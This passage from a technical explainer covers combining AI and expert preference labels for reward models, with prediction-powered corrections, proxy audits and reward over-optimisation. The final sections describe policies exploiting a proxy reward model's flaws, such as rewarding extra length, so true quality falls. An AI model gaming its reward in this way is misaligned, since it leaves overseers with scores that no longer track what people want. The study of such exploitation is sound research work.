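Using a confidence threshold means assuming that confidence is the right guide to which pairs people should label. HyPER, the method in *Hybrid Preferences*, instead learns from experiments which pairs are worth sending to people. For these experiments, Miranda and colleagues built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by both Prolific crowd workers and GPT-4. They could then combine the two sources of labels in any mixture and measure how good a reward model it produced.

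Training a reward model on every possible mixture would be impossible, so they trained a *performance prediction model* to estimate the result. Its inputs are counts of the pairs sent to people that have certain characteristics, such as a long prompt or two very similar answers. Its output is the expected RewardBench score of a reward model trained on that mixture. It uses quadratic regression, which in its simplest form is

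$$\hat s = a + \sum_j \left(b_j n_j + c_j n_j^2\right)$$

where $n_j$ is the number of pairs with characteristic $j$ that go to people, and the experiments determine $a$, $b_j$ and $c_j$. The squared term allows for diminishing returns. If $n_j$ is in thousands, $b_j$ is 2 and $c_j$ is −0.25, the predicted benefit peaks at 4,000 pairs and then falls. The developer simulates many mixtures, predicts a score for each, and chooses the best.

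On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels produced a better reward model than human labels alone. Mixed labels also beat all-human labels on three existing datasets, HelpSteer2, Chatbot Arena and AlpacaFarm. The gains on RewardBench were 7 to 13%, partly because the mixtures were chosen to do well on that benchmark. Miranda and colleagues found a smaller advantage of 2 to 3% when the reward models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks.

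Prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity benefited most from human labels. Miranda and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can handle the simple prompts, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for a model. This may not apply to specialists. A pharmacist would have something to add on a complicated drug interaction even if a crowd worker may not, so the hardest prompts could be the best ones to send to an expert.

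HyPER measures the value of a human label by whether it raises the RewardBench score, and doesn't assume that people are always correct. A hospital using the method would need its own test of what its physicians prefer, and enough pairs labelled by both physicians and the proxy to fit the predictor. If that took 10,000 expert labels and the method then saved 63% of expert labels on later datasets, the hospital would have to label about 16,000 more pairs to save as many expert labels as it had used. The first 10,000 labels would still be useful for training, so they wouldn't be only a setup cost. For a single small project, though, a threshold is much cheaper to set up.

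### A robot-control example

Robot training keeps producing new behaviour, so the proxy and the expert have to share the labelling throughout training. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on eight tasks, such as opening a door. Their method, ROVED, uses a small vision-language model to score how closely an image matches a description of the task. ROVED adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred.

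A separate reward model trains on these preferences. If it gives a label a probability of $P$, the disagreement is $-\ln P$, and two thresholds decide what happens:

- Below the lower threshold, the label stays. This threshold is loose early in training and tightens later.
- Above the upper threshold of $3\ln 10$, the label flips. The reward model must give the label less than one chance in a thousand.
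- Between them, the pair can go to the expert, up to a quarter of the 128 pairs drawn in each round.

The expert's answers are also used to fine-tune the vision-language model, which improves its later labels. When Ghosh and colleagues left out this step, success rates rose and then fell.

ROVED matched PEBBLE, an established method that gets every label from the expert, with about half as many expert queries on most tasks and 80% fewer on a drawer-opening task. Randomly choosing which pairs the expert labels gave worse results. Once fine-tuned on one task, the vision-language model could also help with a related one, where ROVED matched PEBBLE using 2,500 queries instead of 25,000.

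The paper allows the expert to be a person or a large model and doesn't specify which gave the main labels. An earlier version, *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025), describes these labels as human feedback. On five tasks, its method matched PEBBLE with 1,000 labels instead of 2,000. In another test, with no human labels, the filter amplified the vision-language model's errors and the robots performed poorly.

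### Confident errors never reach the expert

All the methods that send pairs to the expert based on uncertainty or disagreement miss the pairs that the proxy labels wrongly but confidently. Those pairs stay in the dataset with the wrong label, and increasing the budget for uncertain pairs won't correct them.

The experiments with DeepSeek-R1 give some idea of how much this matters. Xu, Lu and colleagues also tested their method on RM-Bench, whose hard level pairs a correct answer with a better-presented wrong one. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

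| Level | Small model alone | 44% sent at random | 44% sent by uncertainty | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| Normal | 72.0 | 81.3 | 86.9 | 91.3 |
| Hard | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

On easy pairs, sending the most uncertain 44% to an expert achieved nearly all the improvement available from sending everything. On hard pairs, it achieved only 60% of that improvement. The uncertainty measure was worst at finding the errors that most need an expert, probably because a polished wrong answer looks much like the good answers in the training data and so gets a low uncertainty score.

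RLTHF and ROVED look for disagreement between two models, which can catch some confident mistakes. But in RLTHF the reward model learns from the labels of the AI judge, GPT-4o, so it can expose occasional slips but not consistent biases. If GPT-4o always prefers the more confident medical answer, the reward model learns to prefer it too, and those labels end up among the most trusted. The flipping rule may also reverse a correct label on an unusual case, without human review, because the label strongly contradicts the general pattern.

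According to *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot skills, vision-language models have a similar problem: they are often overconfident when choosing between two behaviours. HyPER is less vulnerable to this because it can learn that GPT-4's labels do harm on a certain type of prompt, even when GPT-4's confidence is high. But it can learn this only for characteristics that its designers chose to count.

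Average calibration doesn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the most confident group in the example includes 200 pairs about drugs in pregnancy, and all 160 of the group's wrong labels are among them. The proxy is then wrong on 80% of these pairs, with at least 95% confidence on each. The group's overall error rate is still 4%, so the proxy's confidence looks accurate, but a policy trained on these labels would learn to give dangerous advice.

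The simplest remedy is to send the expert a random share of the confident pairs as well. With 1,000 queries, a developer could spend 800 on the least confident pairs and 200 on a random sample of the 7,000 pairs with at least 80% confidence. The sample would contain about 15 wrong labels, of which four or five would probably concern pregnancy. An attentive reader could notice the pattern from those and send all 200 pairs about pregnancy to the expert. The loss is small, since the 1,000 queries would directly correct about 350 labels, compared with 420 if they all went to the least confident pairs, and the developer could drop the 200 uncertain pairs left over.

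If an error affects a fraction $q$ of the confident pairs, a random sample of about $3/q$ pairs has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of it. That is about 130 queries for the pregnancy error, and 3,000 for an error affecting one pair in a thousand, which few developers could afford. Sampling separately from each subject helps if the developer knows where mistakes would be most harmful. The sample should also include automatically flipped labels.

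RLTHF includes a small check of this kind. Before the first round, people review a sample of the most trusted AI labels to see whether the AI judge has badly misunderstood the task. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs of HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues never found such a misunderstanding. A sample of that size could also reveal a common confident error, but they did not test how many such errors the check would catch or how often to repeat it. Repeating it in every round seems sensible, because each new reward model can acquire new errors.

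The developer should record the random share separately from the other expert labels, because only the random share gives a fair estimate of the proxy's error rate. The developer can also use the random share to remove bias from the proxy's average scores.

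## Correcting the proxy's errors with a small expert sample

A random sample of expert labels can correct the average of the proxy's labels, though it can't show which labels outside the sample are wrong. Suppose a developer wants to know how often the expert would prefer a new policy's answers to the old policy's. The proxy can judge thousands of pairs of answers, but it may favour the new policy for a bad reason, such as the length of its answers. The developer asks the expert to judge a few hundred random pairs, subtracts the proxy's average on those pairs from the expert's, and adds the difference to the proxy's average over the large pool. This method, called *prediction-powered inference*, dates from 2023.

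### Estimating a win rate

The general formula includes a weight $\lambda$ that controls how much the estimate relies on the proxy. In the form that Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply to machine translation, it is

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{pool}} + \big(\bar z - \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of the expert's labels on the sample, $\bar g_{\text{sample}}$ is the average of the proxy's labels on the same items, and $\bar g_{\text{pool}}$ is the proxy's average over the rest of the pool. The estimate does not use the proxy when $\lambda = 0$, and when $\lambda = 1$ it equals the proxy's pool average plus the average gap on the sample (expert label minus proxy label).

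Because the sample is random, the two proxy averages have the same expected value, however biased the proxy is. For any fixed $\lambda$, they cancel in expectation and leave the expected value of the expert's labels, so the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the expert judges 300 random pairs, with these results:

| | Proxy prefers new policy | Proxy prefers old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert prefers new policy | 150 | 21 |
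| Expert prefers old policy | 48 | 81 |

The new policy wins 57% of these pairs according to the expert and 66% according to the proxy. On 10,000 other pairs, it wins 64% according to the proxy. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected win rate is 64 + (57 − 66), or 55%. The best $\lambda$ for these data is about 0.54, which gives 55.9%.

The typical error is 2.9 points with the expert's labels alone, 2.8 with a weight of 1, and 2.4 with the best weight. At the best weight, the 300 expert labels give about the same accuracy as 410 would alone. The proxy's uncorrected average has a sampling error of half a point, but it is about nine points too high.

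The best weight depends on quantities the developer has to estimate. Estimating them from the same 300 labels introduces a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. With very few labels, the usual confidence intervals can also be unreliable, so Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

### How many expert labels the correction saves

Let $n$ be the number of expert labels and $N$ the number of other items in the pool. The variance of the estimate is

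$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{n} - \frac{2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)}{n} + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(g)\left(\frac1n+\frac1N\right)$$

The second term is the benefit of a proxy that tends to agree with the expert, and the third is the noise that the proxy adds. Choosing $\lambda$ to minimise the total gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(g)}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

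where $\rho$ is the correlation between the expert's labels and the proxy's. With a very large pool, the bracket becomes $1-\rho^2$. The number of expert labels needed for a given accuracy then falls by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

The last column of the table gives the agreement rate for each correlation when the expert and the proxy both choose each side half the time.

| Correlation | Saving factor | Expert labels needed instead of 1,000 | Agreement |
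|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 910 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 360 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 | 95% |

These savings are much smaller than those reported for methods that train policies. RLTHF, for example, matched full human annotation with 6% of the human labels. An unbiased estimate could save that much only with a correlation of 0.97, or about 98.5% agreement, and RLTHF's final labels agreed with its reference labels less than 90% of the time. RLTHF could save more because it left the remaining errors in the data and its success was measured by the policy's test performance. That can be a sensible trade, but it offers no protection against errors in something the test doesn't measure.

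Gao and colleagues recommend choosing an automatic judge by the share of labels it would save, which is roughly $\rho^2$. When they compare two systems, $\rho$ is the correlation across items between the human and automatic score differences. A judge that consistently scores the worse system higher would save as many labels as one that is consistently right, because the correction reverses the sign of its score differences.

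Agreement alone can be misleading. If 95% of a policy's answers are safe and a judge labels a random 95% of them safe, the judge agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and has no bias on average. But its labels are unrelated to the expert's, so using it doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

### When the judge is no better than the policy

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what a judge can save in evaluating a model that is at least as good as the judge. Let $b$ be the share of items on which the model succeeds, and let the judge's verdict match the truth on a share $a$. If

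$$0.5 \le a \le b$$

then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can't save more than half of the expert labels, even with an unlimited pool.

This is because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge misjudges 100 of the answers. At best, the judge marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong, along with 100 correct ones, so it is right about only half of the answers it marks as wrong. The squared correlation is then 0.44. If some of its mistakes are wrong answers marked correct, the correlation is lower.

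The proof covers every unbiased estimator, not just prediction-powered inference. It assumes that both scores are yes or no, that the expert labels a random sample, and that the developer doesn't model how the judge's errors vary with the prompt. Dorner and colleagues also extend the limit for prediction-powered inference to judges that give probabilities and to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's number of mistakes can save at most a factor of $2/\varepsilon$, so one with a quarter as many mistakes could save up to a factor of eight.

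In the experiments, savings were usually below the limit even when its conditions didn't hold. On MMLU, leading models of 2024 saved more than half of the labels only when they judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts chose between chatbots' answers, GPT-4 sometimes nearly halved the number of labels needed but never did better. GPT-4 reportedly agreed with the experts 85% of the time, which would mean a saving factor of 1.96 if the choices were evenly split.

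The limit may not apply to a proxy built from expert labels, because Dorner and colleagues make an exception for specialised judges and for tasks where judging is much easier than answering. It also doesn't cover close contests between policies. In the win-rate example, the proxy agrees with the expert 77% of the time and the policy wins only 57% of the time, so $a$ is greater than $b$. The saving is still only about a quarter, because 77% agreement is not very high.

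Without a correction, a judge weaker than the models it scores can rank them in reverse order. If each new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, the judge marks each extra correct answer wrong. When questions have only two possible answers, the best model therefore gets the lowest score.

### Sampling hard items more often

The expert sample doesn't have to give every item the same chance, provided that the developer knows each item's chance and it is never zero. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* uses the estimate

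$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(g_t+\frac{\xi_t}{q_t}(z_t-g_t)\right)$$

where $q_t$ is the probability of sending item $t$ to the expert and $\xi_t$ is 1 if it goes and 0 if it doesn't. The gap on an item with a one-in-twenty chance counts twenty times, on behalf of the similar items that the expert never saw. Sending every pair below a confidence threshold and none above it would break this method, because no weight can make up for a probability of zero.

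If every item has the same chance, the most economical probability is

$$q=\sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_E}\cdot\frac{e}{\mathrm{Var}(z)-e}}$$

where $c_P$ and $c_E$ are the prices of a proxy and an expert label and $e$ is the average squared gap between them. For yes-or-no labels, $e$ is the rate of disagreement. When $e$ gets close to $\mathrm{Var}(z)$, the rule sends everything to the expert, because this estimate gives the proxy a fixed weight of 1. For evenly split choices, the proxy therefore has to agree with the expert more than 75% of the time to be any use.

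Suppose each judgement costs $10 from a physician and one cent from the proxy, and the two disagree on 10% of evenly split pairs. The rule sends 2.6% of pairs to the physician, and the estimate costs 43% as much as an equally accurate one from the physician alone.

If the proxy is less accurate on some items than others, the best probability of sending an item to the expert is proportional to the square root of the expected squared gap between proxy and expert on that item, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the proxy disagrees with the physician on 10% of pairs overall, with a rate of 2% on three-quarters of the pairs and 34% on the rest. Sending the physician 1.2% of the easy pairs and 4.8% of the hard ones then reduces the cost from 43% to 28%.

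These calculations assume that the developer knows the proxy's error rates. A wrong guess leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it very noisy. If the developer believed that a group of pairs had one error in 10,000, the physician would review about one pair in 1,200, and a single error found there would count 1,200 times. Setting a minimum probability of review prevents this with little loss of efficiency.

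*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights when each choice of comparison depends on earlier results. Public leaderboards collect votes this way, for instance by showing closely ranked models more often. The method reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic tests. The paper also proves that, with an imperfect judge, some random sampling must continue to keep the rankings reliable. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the correction to several judges with different prices and a shared budget.

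### When the proxy is useful on only some items

Using one weight for the whole pool can waste a proxy that is good at some questions and bad at others. Suppose half of the pairs depend on medical facts, where the proxy agrees with the physician 80% of the time, and half on tone, where it agrees 20% of the time. Overall agreement is 50%, the correlation is zero, and the best single weight is zero, so the developer would discard the proxy's labels even on the medical pairs, where they are useful.

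Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, propose using the proxy only where it helps. The filter has to apply to both the expert's sample and the rest of the pool, so that the proxy's two averages still cancel and the estimate stays unbiased. In this example, recording the proxy's preference as plus or minus one half on factual pairs and as zero on the others would save 18% of the expert labels. Giving the tone pairs a negative weight would save 36%, since the proxy is reliably wrong about them. Filtering makes more sense where the proxy's labels are just noise.

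In practice, the developer has to find the useful region from the same few expert labels. Xu and Sun prove that this can work well when few items lie close to the region's boundary, and report savings from applying it to language model evaluation. With 300 labels, trying a few obvious divisions, such as subject or answer length, would be safer than searching through dozens.

### Putting the correction into the training loss

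The same idea can correct the loss that trains a policy. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, did this for models that generate images. If $\ell(\pi; z)$ is the DPO loss of policy $\pi$ on a pair with label $z$, and $\hat z$ is the proxy's label, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)+\frac1n\sum_{\text{expert pairs}}\big[\ell(\pi;z_i)-\ell(\pi;\hat z_i)\big]$$

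For any fixed policy, its expected value is the loss that expert labels on every pair would give.

This is equivalent to ordinary training with altered labels. Pairs without an expert label keep the proxy's. On the others, the training target becomes

$$\hat z+\frac{n+N}{n}(z-\hat z)$$

If a quarter of the pairs have expert labels, the multiplier is 4. When the proxy labels a pair 1 (first image preferred) and the expert labels it 0 (second image preferred), the target is 1 + 4(0 − 1), or −3. The target overshoots the expert's label to make up for similar mistakes on pairs that no expert checked.

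It also makes memorisation more dangerous. In ordinary training, the push on a pair shrinks as the policy learns its label. With a target of −3, the push is always at least three times the largest from an ordinary label, so the policy can keep lowering its loss by memorising the few pairs where the proxy was wrong. The loss is unbiased for a fixed policy, but training selects for a low loss, which may be due partly to noise.

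Pham and colleagues started with 5,000 image pairs that people had judged. They kept 1,250 of the human labels and had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model label the other 3,750 pairs. They repeated this with a second dataset and trained two image models, SD1.5 and SDXL. The scores below are from PickScore, which automatically estimates how much people would like an image.

| Dataset and model | 1,250 human labels | Human and AI labels, uncorrected | Human and AI labels, corrected | 5,000 human labels |
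|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA, SD1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

The corrected loss did about as well as 5,000 human labels in every row, and better than the uncorrected mixture in three of the four. It also held up better as the proxy labelled more pairs. With about 1,200 human labels and 98,000 AI labels, the score was 21.89 with the corrected loss and 21.69 with the uncorrected mixture.

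But these results don't show that the correction replaces three-quarters of human labels. The Qwen model agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. By the formula for averages, 1,250 human labels and 3,750 AI labels with that rate of agreement are equivalent to about 1,700 human labels, not 5,000. On HPDv2 with SD1.5, quadrupling the number of human labels didn't raise the score, so the test could hardly have detected a shortfall.

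Another of the paper's experiments suggests how noisy the scores are. CLIP, an older image-text model, agreed with people only about half the time, which is no better than guessing, so its labels should add nothing to the 1,250 human ones. They didn't improve the score in three of the four settings, but on FiFA with SD1.5 the corrected score rose from 21.76 to 21.90. A gain of that size can therefore appear even when the proxy provides no useful information.

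Gemini 2.5 Flash also compared images for 200 prompts and preferred the corrected SDXL model to the one trained on all the human labels, by about 57% to 30%. Human labels on every pair contain at least as much information about human preferences, so the result may reflect preferences that Gemini shares with the Qwen model.

The method also requires a proxy not trained on the expert labels used for the correction. A proxy that has memorised those labels will reproduce them, so the measured gap will be close to zero and its errors elsewhere will go uncorrected. A developer who builds a proxy from 1,000 expert labels can either collect a separate sample for the correction or train two proxies, each on half of the labels, and correct each with the other half. Audit labels can correct a reported win rate, but once the developer uses them in training, a new audit set is needed.

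### The same correction for language models

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same loss to language models, with added weights for cases where the expert's pairs come from a different model than the proxy's. If the two sources match, the paper's error bound has a term proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which expert and proxy disagree and $n$ is the number of expert labels. Halving the disagreement rate would therefore halve the number of expert labels needed to keep that term the same.

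In the main experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated the proxy by randomly reversing 40% of the labels, then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. In a more realistic test, they used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy and a 30-billion-parameter one as the expert. The table gives win rates at a low sampling temperature. The opponents and graders differ between rows, so figures are comparable only within a row.

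| Task | Expert | Uncorrected mixture | Corrected | All expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | Larger Qwen model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction clearly beat treating all labels as equally reliable. But the comparison lacks a policy trained with ordinary DPO on only the expert-labeled fifth of the data, which would probably have been a strong competitor. With 40% of labels reversed and choices evenly split, the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's labels is only 0.2, so the proxy could reduce the number of expert labels needed by about 4%. The weak Qwen judge agreed with the larger model 62% of the time, which would give a reduction of about 6%. The corrected loss could even be noisier than one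 that ignores the proxy, because it gives the proxy a fixed weight of 1.

Results for DIPO, a second method in the same paper, give some evidence that the weight matters. DIPO corrects an estimate of the policy's win rate during training. A variant called DIPO+ adds a second estimate from the expert labels alone, which in effect halves the proxy's weight. On summaries, with a small Qwen model as the expert, the win rate was 66.2% without a correction, 71.7% with DIPO and 77.6% with DIPO+, compared with 85.3% when the expert provided every label. DIPO+ also doubles the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the lower proxy weight may not explain the whole gain.

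Before using a corrected loss, a developer should train one policy on the expert labels alone. If the proxy agrees with the expert only 60 or 65% of the time, that policy will probably do as well as one trained with the corrected loss.

### Paying for true labels or for choices

An expert can also correct AI labels by saying which of two labels for the same item is closer to the truth, which is usually quicker than working out the true label. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a budget between these comparisons and true labels. In one example, two models estimate the risk of an online post, and a moderator can either quickly choose the better estimate or spend longer investigating the post to establish the true risk. The moderator is comparing two AI labels for one item rather than two answers to a prompt.

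They find that some true labels are always necessary. If two models score an answer 2 and 3 and the expert would give it a 5, the expert will choose the 3, and no number of such choices will reveal the 5. It is worth buying choices in addition to labels when the information they add justifies their price.

The method starts with a small set of true labels and estimates how much each kind of query would reduce the final error. It then assigns each remaining item probabilities of receiving a true label, a choice or neither, and reweights the results. Under its assumptions, the method is never worse than a natural baseline strategy, even if some of its estimates are poor.

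Dong and colleagues tested the method on the relationship between hedging language and politeness in online requests, using AI labels from GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model, and it did significantly better than the baselines. However, they simulated the choices by computing which AI score was closer to the existing human score, so every choice was consistent with the true label. Real annotators would sometimes choose the wrong score, especially when the two were close, which would make their choices less valuable.

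The result gives a developer who scores answers from 0 to 5 a reason to have the expert score some answers from scratch, as well as choose between the proxies' scores. It doesn't mean that ordinary preference pairs need scores, because when the goal is to learn which of two answers the expert prefers, the expert's choice is the true label.

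## Testing the proxy and noticing when training exploits it

A proxy that looks good at the start can still fail during training, because training changes the policy's answers and favours those the proxy overrates. A developer therefore needs to test the proxy on the policy's answers before training, then keep testing the policy as it changes.

### The audit before training

To build the audit set, the developer samples prompts at random from those planned for training, has the policy write two answers to each, and asks the expert to choose between them. The proxy judges the same pairs. If it agrees with the expert on a share $a$ of $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is

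$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 75% agreement, about 290 comparisons give a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way, and about 800 give 3 points. At $10 per comparison, the price assumed earlier for a physician, those cost $2,900 and $8,000.

The margin of error is wider for each type of prompt than for the whole set. If 290 pairs divide evenly among five types, each type has 58 pairs and a margin of 11 points. With that margin, the developer can notice that a proxy with 80% agreement elsewhere does no better than chance on drug interactions, but can't tell 70% agreement from 78%. If errors on one type would do the most harm, the developer should buy extra labels for that type and give its labels less weight in the overall figure.

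Whether 75% is a good result depends on how often experts agree with each other, so a second expert should judge some of the same pairs, perhaps 100. If two experts agree on a share $A$ of pairs, the best possible proxy would agree with one of them at a rate between

$$A \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If $A$ = 75%, the highest agreement a proxy can reach is between 75% and 85%. It is 75% if experts are unanimous on half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 85% if an expert has the same 15% chance of departing from the majority verdict on every pair. A proxy with 75% agreement might therefore have no room to improve, or it might be able to gain another 10 points.

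The answers used to audit the proxy have to come from the policy being trained. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model entirely on other models' answers from UltraFeedback. It correctly ranked 76% of answer pairs from that dataset, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it would be used to train.

### Why agreement is not enough

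Suppose a proxy gives garbled text a score of 0 and every fluent answer a score between 0.97 and 0.99, in exactly the order the expert would choose. The proxy agrees perfectly with the expert, but a policy that already writes fluently gets almost the same score whatever it writes, so the scores give reinforcement learning very little signal for improving the policy.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the variance of the proxy's scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

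$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers. They prove that the time needed to raise true quality by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the proxy is.

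To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model by reinforcement learning with several proxies. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the expert. One artificial proxy ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but with the scores closer together. The table shows some of the proxies, rescaled to make their variances comparable.

| Proxy | Score variance | Agreement, policy's answers | Agreement, UltraFeedback answers |
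|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed proxy than with less accurate ones. Even with ArmoRM as the measure of success, training on an ordinary proxy could work better than training on ArmoRM for the first couple of passes through the prompts. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance, −0.28 with agreement on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations cover only a handful of proxies, and the negative one is probably due in large part to the artificial squeezed proxy.

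Agreement matters more in longer runs. With the ordinary proxies, true quality levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and could then fall. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies, and the best model depended on the policy. Training with the highest-variance model increased that model's scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise correspondingly.

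The developer can measure variance without expert queries by putting the candidate proxies on a common scale and using each one to score ten answers to each of a few hundred prompts. Variance matters mainly for reinforcement learning. If the proxy only picks the best and worst answers for DPO, the policy learns from the order of the scores, so the size of the gaps should make little difference.

### What benchmarks predict

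A public benchmark tests a proxy on answers from models other than the one being trained, so it has the same weakness as an off-policy audit. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Scores on the test predict well how a reward model will perform in *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on seven other benchmarks when each reward model chose from 16 answers.

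Benchmark scores are a much weaker guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO. Very low scores did predict poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 50 to 68 produced similar policies, about as good as one trained with DPO on the same data. Some high-scoring reward models barely helped, and these had started from a different model than the policy or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts, rather than simply download that reward model.

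Best-of-n can also test the proxy before training. The proxy picks the best of 16 policy answers to each of 300 prompts, and the expert compares each pick with a random one of the other 15. If the expert prefers the proxy's picks less than about 56% of the time, the result could be chance, and a full training run on that proxy would be risky. The test costs $3,000 at the physician's price.

### How over-optimisation was first measured

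Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can safely be optimised against a proxy in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the expert. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, and tracked the policy's gold score.

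The gold score rose and then fell as the policy drifted from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $R$ is the gain in gold score, $\alpha$ sets the early rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly exploitation eats into it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, and has vanished by the time $d$ reaches 5. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the safe distance and the peak gain. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$.

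The fall in the gold score probably comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random noise in the proxy's scores does not explain the fall. If the noise is normally distributed and varies as much as quality does, half of any rise in the proxy's score reflects better quality, so the gold score rises more slowly but never drops.

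More labels delayed the fall and raised the peak. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. The 2,000-comparison threshold is unlikely to hold for every proxy today, because these were GPT-3 models with a new scoring layer, and a developer can now start from a model that already judges well. The small 2024 evaluator, for example, was useful after 1,500 scores.

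### Matching the drift to the number of labels

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise the limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy.

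Because the logarithm grows slowly, going from 1,500 to 15,000 comparisons with $p$ at 1 raises the useful drift from 8.0 to 10.3 and the maximum gain by only 13%. A developer who buys ten times as many labels should therefore loosen the drift limit only slightly.

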